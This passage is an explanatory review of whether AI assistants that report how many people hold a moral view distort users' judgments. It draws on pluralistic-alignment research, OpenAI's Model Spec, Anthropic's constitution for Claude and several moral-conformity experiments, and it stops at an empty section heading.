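# Does Showing Users How Many Others Agree Distort Their Moral Judgment?

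## What it means for an assistant to report what others think

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer a moral question by reporting how many people hold each view. Suppose a user has hidden a large inheritance from their partner and asks whether that was wrong. The assistant answers that 62% of people surveyed say yes and 38% say no.

The user might find this useful, because hardly anyone can poll strangers about their private life, and a person who has kept a secret for years may have a poor sense of how it looks to others. But the answer could also move the user towards "yes" simply because more people said yes. Assessing this influence takes both psychology, to measure how far people shift when they learn what others think, and philosophy, to work out how far they should.

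The assistant's answer is an opinion figure, which states how many people in some group hold each view without giving reasons. The 62% is the displayed share. The reference population is the group the figure describes, such as US adults or the users of one forum. The assistant in the example never names its reference population, so "people asked" could mean almost anyone.

### Counts without reasons

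Instead of reporting the 62% figure, the assistant could have advised the user to tell their partner about the money before a letter from the bank revealed it. The figure leaves open what to do next, since a user can accept that hiding the money was wrong and still doubt that confessing now would do any good. The assistant could also have argued that the partner has been making decisions about rent and savings with a false picture of what the couple can afford. The user could test that argument against their own case and reject it if, for instance, the couple never pooled their money, but they can't test the 62% figure that way. Or the assistant could have laid out the range of views: some people think partners owe each other full openness about money, others think an inheritance belongs to the heir alone, and others think it depends on what the couple had promised each other. That answer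 would include reasons, which the figure lacks, but not how many people hold each view.

Assistants' answers often mix reports of what others think with arguments. An assistant may give the percentages and then argue for the majority side, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the percentages or the argument influenced the user.

An opinion figure reports aggregated opinion, which is the judgments of many people collected, counted and summarized. Polls, star ratings and counts of likes are all examples. Oktar and Lombrozo contrast it with ordinary testimony in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, a review of work in psychology, philosophy and political science. A child who tells their mother that they didn't break the vase also gives a reason (they were with their father that afternoon), and the mother can watch the child's face. Aggregated opinion leaves out such reasons and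 facial cues, but it covers more people than anyone could question one by one.

The content is simple but the history behind it is not. Oktar and Lombrozo divide that history into five stages, and someone made a choice about the inheritance figure at each of them:

- Sampling: who answered. A random sample of a country's adults and the volunteers on a relationship forum are very different crowds.
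- Measurement: what the question was. "Was it wrong?" forces a yes or no, where a scale from 0 to 100 would let people call it a little wrong.
- Collection: how the answers came in. People disclose more in anonymous online surveys than face to face, but they also answer more carelessly.
- Summarization: what the pollster kept. Many different spreads of opinion produce the same average.
- Presentation: how the result looks to the user. "62%", "most people" and a bar chart might all describe the same data.

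With only three options at each stage there would already be 243 kinds of aggregated opinion, by their count. The user sees one number and usually none of the choices. (The number may also be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

A bare count is also what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether one has judged well rather than about the question itself. Oktar and Lombrozo use the example of working out 5 + 5 × 5 and then learning that half of one's friends got a different answer. That is a good reason to check the working, but not a reason why 30 or 50 is correct, since the order of operations settles that. The strength of such evidence depends on how reliable the other people are, so to use the 62% properly, a user needs some idea of who they were and whether they judge such cases well, and the assistant's answer includes neither.

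### Judgment, reasoning and distortion

A moral judgment is a verdict, such as that hiding the money was wrong, that it wasn't, or that it was wrong but forgivable. Moral reasoning is reaching a verdict by weighing considerations, such as the partner's reliance on a shared budget or a grandmother's wish that the money stay in the family. Either can change without the other. One user reads the 62% and switches verdict without any reasoning. Another reads it, feels irritated, spends an hour working out why so many people disagree, and keeps their original verdict. A researcher who recorded only verdicts would find an effect on the first user but not the second, although the figure arguably did more for the second user's thinking.

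Moral conformity is any shift in a person's moral judgment towards a group's view after learning that view. Psychologists usually separate two causes. Normative influence occurs when people move towards others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Informational influence occurs when they treat the others' view as evidence about the question. Normative influence may be weak in a private chat with an assistant, since the 62% will never find out what the user concluded. It could still matter, because people imagine how others would judge them, and the user's in-laws may well agree with the majority.

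Oktar and Lombrozo use the words a little differently. They reserve "conforming" for movement under social pressure, use "learning" for drawing conclusions about the world from what others think, and add "ignoring" for people who don't move at all. In their example, someone who accepts climate change reads that 87% of a group deny it, but thinks this group is wrong more often than right. Conforming would move this person towards denial, while learning would make them *more* confident in climate change, because an unreliable group denies it. So treating opinion as information need not mean following it. A user who thought the people asked were hopeless judges of other couples' finances could read "62% say yes" and sensibly feel no worse about the inheritance. Almost all the experiments behind their review took place in the United States, so it is fairly unclear how common each response is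 elsewhere.

As a working definition, distortion is a change of judgment that is larger than the opinion figure warrants as evidence, or that replaces the person's own weighing of reasons. For example, a user may be confident that hiding the money was fine because the grandmother had asked for it. If the user sees the figure, becomes slightly less sure, and wonders what the majority noticed, that seems reasonable. If the user instead becomes certain it was wrong, the change is too large, because more than a third of people disagree with the majority. If the user settles on "probably wrong" but stops thinking about the grandmother, that is also distortion, because the figure has replaced the user's own weighing of reasons, even if the evidence roughly supports "probably wrong".

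Normative influence will nearly always count as distortion on this definition, since a wish to avoid disapproval is not evidence about inheritances. Informational influence may or may not count. Applying the first half of the definition requires a view on how much a 62% majority warrants on a moral question, and philosophers dispute this; some would say it warrants nothing. The second half is easier to state but harder to observe, because it concerns what happened in someone's mind.

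### Matching a population and describing it

Some of the interest in assistants that reflect what many people think comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that represent the variation in human preferences instead of a single preferred answer. The phrase covers several aims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works and sorted the aims into three:

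- Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views that people hold on an issue. (The Overton window is the range of positions that a public finds acceptable.)
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified, such as a particular group or value.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as people in a reference population give it.

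Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer presents the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and leaving them as they are. A steerable model told to put access for people with limited mobility first reasons coherently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model picks them at those rates. Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional aim as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g). For a question x and a reference group g, the probability that the model M gives answer y should be close to the share of humans H in that group who give it.

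Showing users an opinion figure resembles distributional pluralism, in which an assistant's answers match the spread of opinion in a population, but it affects users differently. If 100 users ask about the inheritance, an assistant that *matches* the distribution tells about 62 of them that hiding the money was wrong and about 38 that it wasn't. They see no percentages and need not learn that anyone disagrees. An assistant that *reports* the distribution gives all 100 the same two percentages, so they can all see which side is ahead. Matching is strange from a single user's point of view because the answer depends on luck, but reporting exposes everyone to the majority view precisely because it is more open about the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that fitting a population well does not guarantee a suitable response for any particular user. Studies of how closely models match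 survey answers therefore can't show how being told the survey result affects a person.

The choice of reference population also matters. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups' shares still matches the overall 50–50 split. The inheritance figure could also combine groups that disagree. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 80% of people who pool their money with a partner think the hiding was wrong, compared with 44% of people who keep separate accounts. The overall share is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.62. A user who keeps separate accounts and thinks they did nothing wrong would learn from the 62% that they are in the minority, even though most people who keep separate accounts agree with them.

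Researchers have given much less attention to the Overton aim, which would show users the views without the counts. In the survey, 29 of the 70 works tied a clear aim to a real human population. Some pursued more than one combination of aim and population, which gave 38 entries, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

An assistant might have ordinary reasons to report how many people hold a moral view. The user may have asked, since people who ask "was this wrong?" often also want to know whether others would think so. A figure can correct a user's mistaken belief that everyone would condemn them. It also lets the assistant respond to a moral question without giving its own judgment, which has obvious appeal for a company whose users disagree about morality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)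 acknowledges that models often work where no single moral answer could get everyone's agreement.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version told models to answer questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal with relevant context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance (OpenAI, 2025). It made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, which models were to state clearly are wrong. On topics with several perspectives, models were to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Reporting how many people hold a view fits these instructions very well, because it describes a social norm without taking a stance, and the figure directly measures the view's acceptance.

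Other parts of the same document weigh against that view. OpenAI listed selective emphasis as one way a model might steer a user, and leading with a percentage is a choice of emphasis. In its example of a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the good answer leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change, while the bad one says yes, move on. A reply that 62% of people would leave him falls between the two, because it doesn't decide for the user but does little to help them work out what changed.

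OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new text has five organizing values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that on contested questions the model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach the matter objectively. So under the current rules, a user can ask for the assistant's own verdict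 on the inheritance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may instead raise considerations the person has overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email. The partner's plans for the shared budget clearly count as such a consideration. An opinion figure such as "62% say yes" may not, although learning that others are split might prompt someone to reflect. These are rules for how the models should behave, and OpenAI concedes, as Constantin notes, that its models do not yet fully follow them.

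Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue, with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. In the text published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. One reason is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern is about Claude's own views, but much the same reasoning applies when Claude passes on a majority view, because everyone who asks may hear the same 62% figure.

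Assistants receive many moral questions, even if these are a small part of what people ask. Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), classified a large sample of messages and put 1.9% of them under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share is roughly 340 million a week. Many of those messages raise no moral question, and some moral questions surely fall under other categories, such as a request for help wording an email to a sibling about a will. The figure, which counts messages rather than people, is a rough guide to the demand for personal advice in mid-2025.

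## Experiments that show people how moral opinion is divided

An opinion figure can distort a judgment only if it changes that judgment in some way. Psychologists have tested for such changes by showing people a moral case and a figure for how opinion on it is divided, then asking for a verdict. No group is present and usually nobody offers an argument. This makes the experiments much more like a private chat with an assistant than the classic conformity experiments are, in which participants hear other people answer aloud. At least some of the figures shifted people's answers in every experiment, but the results differ on how large the shift is and whether some majorities have more influence than others.

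### Real splits on everyday dilemmas

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, came closest to the situation of the user with the hidden inheritance. They took 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers say who was at fault. In one post they quote, a millionaire asks about keeping their wealth from a partner. Commenters had left 54,827 verdicts, at least 50 on each dilemma. The researchers counted how many found the poster at fault and how many didn't. They picked mostly divisive dilemmas, and in 105 of the 135, the smaller side held at least 30% of the verdicts.

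The 2,159 participants were adults from the survey site Prolific, and each judged two dilemmas. A participant read the story, chose a verdict and rated their confidence in one of four steps from "uncertain" to "certain". Next came a screen that differed between the four arms of the experiment. The participant then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again. Chen and colleagues assigned people to the arms at random:

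- In the control arm, participants chose a topic label for the dilemma and learned nothing about other people's views.
- In the split arm, they saw what percentage of the Reddit users had agreed and disagreed with them, as a number, a short text and a picture of 100 small human figures in two colors.
- In the certainty arm, they saw how sure each side had sounded, but not how large it was.
- In the combined arm, they saw both the split and the certainty.

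A judgment *weakened* if the participant switched verdict, or kept the verdict but became less confident. It *strengthened* if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident. A switch counts as weakening even if the participant was more confident in the new verdict than in the old one, as happened in 21 of the 95 switches in the split arm. In more than half of all judgments, the participant started at the top of the confidence scale, so the judgment could not strengthen. The last column below leaves those judgments out.

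| Arm | Switched verdict | Kept verdict, less confident | Total weakened | Strengthened, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Split | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Combined | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Seeing how opinion was split tripled the rate at which judgments weakened. Slightly more than half of the weakened judgments in that arm were switched verdicts, and the rest were losses of confidence. Compared with the control arm, seeing the split caused about six extra switches per hundred judgments. The rate of strengthening also tripled, so many people left the experiment surer of what they already thought. Recording only verdicts would have missed most of the changes in the split arm, where 28% of judgments changed in some way but only 9% switched verdict.

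A person in the majority who loses confidence is moving away from the group, so weakening doesn't always mean moral conformity. The rates that Chen and colleagues report for each side imply that about 215 of the 1,072 judgments in the split arm (20%) moved towards the Reddit majority, either because a dissenter weakened or because someone in the majority became surer. About 81 (8%) moved away from it, and 776 (72%) didn't move. Some of the movement away from the majority is easy to understand. A person who assumed that everyone would agree with them, and then learns that 45% don't, has some reason to be less sure even though they are still in the majority.

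The dilemmas ranged from breaches of etiquette to serious harm, and severity made no consistent difference to how often people moved.

### What the random assignment settles

Because chance decided who saw the split, seeing it almost certainly caused the extra changes in that arm. The cause is less clear in the paper's most striking comparison, where 27.3% of minority judgments in the split arm weakened, against 7.9% of majority judgments. Participants' own first verdicts, rather than random assignment, determined whether they were in the minority. Someone whose verdict few Reddit users share may have skimmed the story or guessed, and people who guess might revise their answers more often whatever they see next.

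Chen and colleagues do not report how often minority judgments weakened in the control arm, which would answer this directly, but we can estimate the highest possible rate from their other numbers. About 41% of the judgments in the split arm were minority judgments, and random assignment should have produced a similar share in the control arm, or about 438 of its 1,070 judgments. Only 57 judgments in the control arm weakened, so even if all of them were minority judgments, the rate would be 57/438, or 13%. At least half of the weakening among dissenters in the split arm therefore probably came from seeing the figure.

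In the split arm, the odds of weakening also rose with the share of Reddit users who disagreed. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of those odds as a straight line, and the slope was 4.52 for a move from 0% to 100% disagreement. In the inheritance example, a user who thinks the hiding was fine would see 62% against them, and one who thinks it was wrong would see 38%. The difference is 0.24, so the first user's odds of weakening would be about three times the second's (e^(4.52 × 0.24) ≈ 3). This is an association and is subject to the same doubt about who ends up in the minority, although the model adjusts for initial confidence and several personal traits.

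None of this shows whether the revised judgments were better. A dilemma about a family dispute has no agreed correct answer, so a person counts as weakened whether they drop a sound verdict or a mistaken one. Chen and colleagues say this explicitly. Their results therefore can't show whether people moved further than the figure warranted.

These results also show little about whether the figure replaced people's own reasoning. Participants could choose to explain their second answer, and 32% of the explanations in the split arm mentioned the split. One person wrote that a nearly even division left them a little uncertain, while another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." Most people who mentioned a displayed figure treated it as relevant. But not everyone gave an explanation, and those who did wrote it after deciding, so the explanations are weak evidence about what caused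 the decision.

The experiment differs from a conversation with an assistant in two ways. First, participants had to commit to a verdict before they saw the percentage. A user who asks "was this wrong?" may have no settled view yet, and could be easier to sway or could take the percentage as a starting point. Second, participants answered the same question twice with a percentage shown in between, which may have hinted that the percentage was supposed to matter. The control arm accounts for the effect of being asked twice, but not for that hint. Participants also gave both answers within a few minutes, so it is unclear whether anyone still held their revised view a week later.

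### How sure each side sounds

An assistant could also report how confident people are, and Chen and colleagues tested this on moral questions. They used a language model to classify each Reddit comment as certain or not, checked its labels against human experts' labels, and calculated the share of certain comments on each side. A participant in the combined arm might have learned that 48% of users agreed with them, of whom 88% were certain, and that 52% disagreed, of whom 65% were certain.

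When people saw only how certain each side was, they responded to the certainty of both sides. Their judgments weakened 18.5% of the time when their own side was less certain than the other, and 5.3% of the time when it was at least as certain, the same rate as in the control arm. When people also saw how opinion was split, the certainty of those who disagreed with them no longer had a clear effect, but greater certainty among those who agreed with them was still associated with less weakening.

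Chen and colleagues suggest that the confidence of like-minded others may help minorities hold out against a majority, and that it could equally protect a mistaken judgment from correction. The evidence for the first suggestion is mixed. Minority judgments weakened less often in the combined arm (about 19%) than in the split arm (27%). The comparison is fair because people gave the verdict that placed them in the minority before they saw anything. Within the combined arm, however, minority judgments weakened at similar rates whether the participant's own side was at least as certain as the majority (18.1%) or less certain (20.3%), and the difference is small enough to be chance. Relative certainty made a clear difference only for people in the majority, whose judgments weakened 4.0% of the time when their side was at least as certain as the minority and 11.7% when it was less certain.

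So the extra information may have helped dissenters for another reason, such as a busier display making the headline percentage less prominent. Either way, showing only the split seems to sway dissenters more than also showing some detail about the people behind it.

### True counts, with and without arguments

In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University told some participants how many people had condemned or accepted an act, but not what percentage. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them one of two stories. In one, a family eats its dead pet dog. In the other, the passengers of a sinking lifeboat sacrifice an overweight, injured passenger. Participants rated the act from 0 (completely morally acceptable) to 10 (completely morally condemnable). One group read only the story. A second group also read that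 58 people (65 for the lifeboat story) who had taken the survey before had rated the act as condemnable, and a third read that the same number had rated it as acceptable.

| Story | Told of people who condemned it | Told nothing | Told of people who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog (302 people) | 7.09 | 6.26 | 5.80 |
| Lifeboat (290 people) | 6.08 | 5.43 | 4.82 |

The two counts pushed people's judgments of each story about 1.3 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Neither count moved judgments significantly away from those of the group that was told nothing. The experiment is therefore evidence that opposite counts produce different judgments, but much weaker evidence about the effect of any one count.

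The researchers avoided deception by using real numbers from a previous survey. Since the same number appeared in both versions, at least 58 people must have condemned the family in the dog story and at least 58 must have accepted what it did. The groups differed by more than a point even though each participant read only a true statement about one side. An assistant that told the user with the inheritance only that "thousands of people think this was wrong" could have the same effect without saying anything false. The 62% figure is better, at least in this respect, because it implies the size of the other side.

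A second experiment, with about 1,000 people, added a comment to the count. Some participants read that 75 people had condemned the lifeboat passengers and had said something like "Those barbaric passengers committed a horrible murder!" Others read that 75 people had condemned them on the grounds that passengers have no right to decide who gets thrown off and that taking a life is never acceptable. Other participants read matching comments from people who found the passengers' actions acceptable, and another group again read only the story.

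The researchers measured how far each rating was from the average among people who read only the story, counting the distance as positive if it was in the direction of the comment. Comments that gave reasons moved people by 1.09 points on the dog story and 0.86 on the lifeboat story, while emotional comments moved them by only 0.27 and 0.08. By the same measure, the bare counts in the first experiment moved people by about 0.6 points on both stories.

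This suggests that a count swayed people more when it came with reasons, and less when it came with outrage, than it did alone. The comparison is rough, though, because only the first experiment showed counts without comments, and it had different participants. The two kinds of comment also differed less than their labels suggest. When a separate group rated how rational the comments were on a seven-point scale, the "rational" ones scored 4.71 and the "emotional" ones 4.13. Still, the result is mildly reassuring, because people who merely followed the crowd should have responded to the number and ignored the quality of the comment.

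### Whether some majorities pull harder

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, tested whether people conform to majority opinion on trolley dilemmas, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants had to choose between a consequentialist answer, which favors the sacrifice because of its outcome, and a deontological answer, which rejects it because of a rule, such as the rule against killing. Some saw invented percentages indicating that most previous participants had chosen the consequentialist answer, or that most had chosen the deontological one. People conformed strongly to the deontological majorities but only a little to the consequentialist ones.

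Bostyn and Roets attribute this to concern for reputation. People are choosy about whom they cooperate with, and someone who would kill a stranger to save a larger number of people seems like a risky friend. On this account, participants were reluctant to appear consequentialist even when most others supposedly did. If this is right, normative influence can operate in an anonymous survey, where nobody will judge the participant. It would also mean that an assistant's figure has more influence when the majority favors keeping a promise than when it favors breaking one for a good cause.

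The effect has survived a direct repetition but not much variation. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, repeated the original design with 242 people and got the same result. They then ran a version with 483 people who gave a first judgment before they saw the majority and a final one afterwards. When the analysis took the first judgments into account, both kinds of majority influenced the final ones and the asymmetry disappeared. The same data gave weak support to the original explanation, since deontological majorities did draw some people away from a consequentialist first judgment. (The source is the abstract of a conference talk that the program lists as withdrawn, so it deserves less weight than a full paper.)

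First judgments could matter so much for at least two reasons. One is that people differ greatly in how they answer trolley dilemmas, and knowing each person's first answer removes much of that variation, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The other is that someone who has just committed to an answer may treat the majority as a challenge to it and respond differently from someone who hasn't answered yet. In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter (2023) preregistered a further test with 389 British adults and the ten original dilemmas. Participants again give initial and final judgments, and each sees majorities of both kinds as well as dilemmas with no majority information.

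In Russia, the asymmetry was at first reversed. In *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, Fedorov (2024) gave 18 dilemmas to 72 people and then to another 130. For 12 of the dilemmas, one group read that between 75% and 85% of people had chosen the consequentialist answer, another read that a similar majority had chosen the deontological answer, and a control group saw no figures. For the other six, the first two groups saw nearly even splits, to make the majorities less conspicuous. Participants shown consequentialist majorities gave about one more consequentialist answer out of 12 than the control group did. The deontological majorities had no significant effect.

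Fedorov attributes the second result to the low starting point. The typical participant gave only four consequentialist answers out of 12, and people who already reject most of the sacrifices can't shift much further towards rejecting them. So in a third experiment, with 143 people and 27 dilemmas, Fedorov first checked which answer was more common in the control group and then showed the experimental group a majority of 74% to 87% for the opposite answer. This time, majorities for and against the sacrifice both shifted answers, by about the same amount. The odds were about two to one that a random person who saw the figures gave more answers in their direction than a random person who didn't. The difference was significant in 11 of the 18 dilemmas with a lopsided majority and in none of the nine with a nearly even split.

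Fedorov (2025), in *Moral Conformity and Individual Traits*, then tested 252 people and compared each person's responses under different conditions. Conformity was again equally strong in both directions. About a third (34%) showed pronounced conformity in at least one direction, and personality questionnaires did not predict who they were.

Fedorov also has several criticisms of the original experiments. In the first experiment, 75 of the 91 participants were women, and in Fedorov's third experiment women responded about half as strongly as men to consequentialist majorities. The imbalance seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because the second original sample, of 392 people, was almost evenly balanced between men and women, and Fedorov found no difference between the sexes in conformity in the other experiments.

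A better criticism is that each participant saw a majority on the same side in all ten original dilemmas. Ten large majorities in a row for sacrificing someone may look suspicious, which would give participants good reason to ignore them. Every asymmetric result so far, in either direction, comes from an experiment in which each participant saw large majorities on only one side and judged each dilemma only once. The experiments that asked for an initial judgment, or that showed the same person majorities of both kinds, found no clear asymmetry. Most likely, rule-based and outcome-based majorities have similar influence on average, and the side with more room to gain will look stronger in any particular experiment.

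These results are also hard to apply to assistants because most of the percentages were false, and some were deliberately the reverse of what people in the control group had said. Using false percentages makes it easier to isolate the effect of a number, but participants may discount a figure that doesn't fit what they know of other people. Accurate figures could therefore have a larger effect than these experiments suggest. The effect could also be smaller, because real majorities on contested questions are seldom as large as 80%.

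### Judgments that change with no figure at all

People also change their moral judgments without seeing what others think, so the effect of showing them opinion figures has to be compared with this baseline. For *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Rehren (2020) asked 241 people about the same six sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should sacrifice one life to save others. Between the first and second sessions, 48% of the ratings changed, and between the second and third, 43% did. Most of these were changes of degree, but 14% and then 12% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse.

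The rate depended on the case. Only 6% of ratings crossed the midpoint for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient to harvest organs, while 20% did at first for someone who could redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one. Rehren also found similar rates in other researchers' data on ordinary moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. Between 10% and 20% of those answers crossed the midpoint over one to two and a half years, depending on the type of statement.

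Much of the change in people's judgments looks like wavering. Rehren found that someone who had reversed a judgment once was much more likely to reverse it again a week later, whereas people who had thought of a better argument would presumably stick with their new view. Scores on a questionnaire about willingness to reconsider one's beliefs also did not predict who changed.

For the Reddit dilemmas, seeing the split in opinion raised the share of switched verdicts from 3.2% to 8.9%, which is still less than the share of trolley judgments that reversed in an ordinary week. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used different kinds of cases and asked again within minutes, when people could remember their first answer. But it seems that a single opinion figure usually changes people's judgment no more than their judgment might change on its own in a week.

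Random changes of mind affect a group differently from changes caused by seeing the split. If 14 people in a hundred reverse their judgment and seven go each way, the balance of opinion stays the same. Six extra switches, mostly towards the majority, would change it, and could change it again if many people ask the same assistant. The background rate also matters for interpreting experiments. Without the control arm, one would have attributed the entire 15.9% rate of weakened judgments to the split, when about a third of that would have happened anyway.

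### The experiments side by side

The effect sizes in the table are in different units because some researchers counted verdicts and others averaged ratings. The studies also displayed different shares. Fedorov showed majorities of roughly 80%, while most of the Reddit splits were closer than 70 to 30, so the Reddit results are the better guide to the effect of showing a figure like 62%.

| Study | Design | Sample | Figure shown | Size of shift |
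|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judgment before and after, four random arms | 2,159 adults, mostly in the US, South Africa and the UK | Real percentages from Reddit | 8.9% switched verdict with the split shown, 3.2% in the control arm |
| Duke University, first experiment | One rating, three random groups per story | 592 US adults | True counts for one side | About 1.3 points out of 10 between opposite counts |
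| Duke University, second experiment | One rating, five random groups per story | 1,002 US adults | Counts with a comment | 0.9 to 1.1 points with reasons, 0.1 to 0.3 with emotion |
| Bostyn and Roets | One answer per dilemma, random groups | 91 and 392 people | Invented percentages | Strong towards deontological majorities, little towards consequentialist ones |
| Hennig and Rebholz, repetition | As in the original | 242 people | Invented percentages | Towards deontological majorities only |
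| Hennig and Rebholz, extension | Judgment before and after | 483 people | Invented percentages | Towards both kinds of majority |
| Fedorov, first two experiments | One answer per dilemma, three random groups | 72 and 130 people in Russia | Majorities of 75–85% | About one extra consequentialist answer in 12, no clear deontological shift |
| Fedorov, third experiment | One answer per dilemma, two random groups | 143 people in Russia | Majorities of 74–87%, against the more common answer | Odds of about two to one in both directions |
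| Fedorov, 2025 experiment | Each person compared across conditions | 252 people | Majorities of both kinds | Equal in both directions, pronounced in 34% of people |
| Rehren | Same dilemmas three times, a week apart | 241 people, mostly British | None | 14% and then 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint |

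## Why some people move towards the majority and most do not

Most people who see how many others hold a view keep the judgment they already had, as most did in the Reddit experiment. Those who move towards the majority may have quite different reasons, and whether a shift counts as distortion depends largely on the reason.

### Three processes that look alike

A person may move towards a majority because they want to fit in (normative influence) or because they treat the others as informed (informational influence). They may also infer what is permitted from what is common. For example, a guest who sees a row of shoes by the door infers a rule of the house and takes off their own, without assuming that the hosts have any special knowledge. The rule exists only because people there follow it.

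The processes predict different behavior once the circumstances change:

| Process | Answers are private | The group has gone | The group is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to fit in | Little or no shift | The shift fades | The shift remains if the person wants the group's approval |
| Treating others as informed | Same shift as in public | The shift lasts | The shift shrinks or reverses |
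| Inferring what is permitted | Same shift as in public | The shift lasts while the person expects to live by the group's rules | The shift remains where the group makes the rule, as with shoes |

Real cases are less clear-cut. People can imagine an audience when they are alone, which is how Bostyn and Roets explain conformity in an anonymous survey. Someone who agrees aloud to avoid conflict may also come to believe what they said.

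### Wanting to fit in

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known conformity experiments in the 1950s. A participant sat in a room with six to nine people who were secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of several lines matched another line in length, and the participant answered last. On some rounds all the others gave a plainly wrong answer, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. The result has held up well, and *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) cites a recent repetition with a rate of 33%.

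Asch asked participants afterwards why they had gone along with the majority. Most said either that they thought they must have misunderstood what they saw or that they didn't want to seem out of step. So even in this demonstration of group pressure, people conformed partly because they treated others as informed.

Kundu and Cummins (2013) tested 33 American students on moral dilemmas using Asch's method, and Capuano and Chekroun list the result as a strong conformity effect. In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) then ran a similar experiment on Zoom with 120 adults. They randomly assigned people to judge 12 dilemmas either without other participants or after hearing the answers of four actors posing as participants. On eight dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research.

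Nobody in the solitary group accepted a doctor killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% did after four actors had accepted it. In another dilemma, a clinic director could stop one woman's dialysis, which would kill her, to spare two other patients two days of serious nausea. Acceptance rose from 5% to 23%. Answers shifted towards the actors' on all eight dilemmas, by an average of about 14 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on only four, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. They had expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are harder and more subjective than comparing lines, but they seem to have found less.

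The Zoom experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The researchers recorded only what people said in front of the others, not what they judged privately before or after. They acknowledge that some participants may have endorsed a choice they still thought wrong.

Aramovich and colleagues (2012) compared public and private answers from 170 students who discussed torture in an online chat. As Capuano and Chekroun summarize it, the students conformed more in public than in private, as expected if they wanted to fit in. But the majority still influenced the opinions they gave after the conversation. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate going along with a group from real changes of belief. In it, 127 people chatted with three AI agents and reported their opinion and confidence five times.

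Seeing on a screen how many others agree involves much less social pressure than facing a group of people. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) found in *Conformorality* that people conform on moral questions especially when the presence of others is strong. According to Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, the effect disappeared when participants only read the others' answers on a computer and typed their own.

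Yet percentages on a screen do shift opinions in other experiments, including the one with the Reddit dilemmas. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed increased conformity to the majority beyond the effect of reading the comments. In polarized discussions, AI-written summaries of the arguments made opinion look more balanced than it was, and readers changed their opinions less.

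The wish to fit in is probably weak in a private chat, but it could matter more if the figure describes people the user cares about. When researchers in Bosnia and Herzegovina repeated Asch's experiment with 76 political science students, the students conformed more to a majority from their own group. Users may therefore feel more pressure when an assistant reports what "people in your church" think about the inheritance than when it reports what "people" think.

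### Treating others as informed

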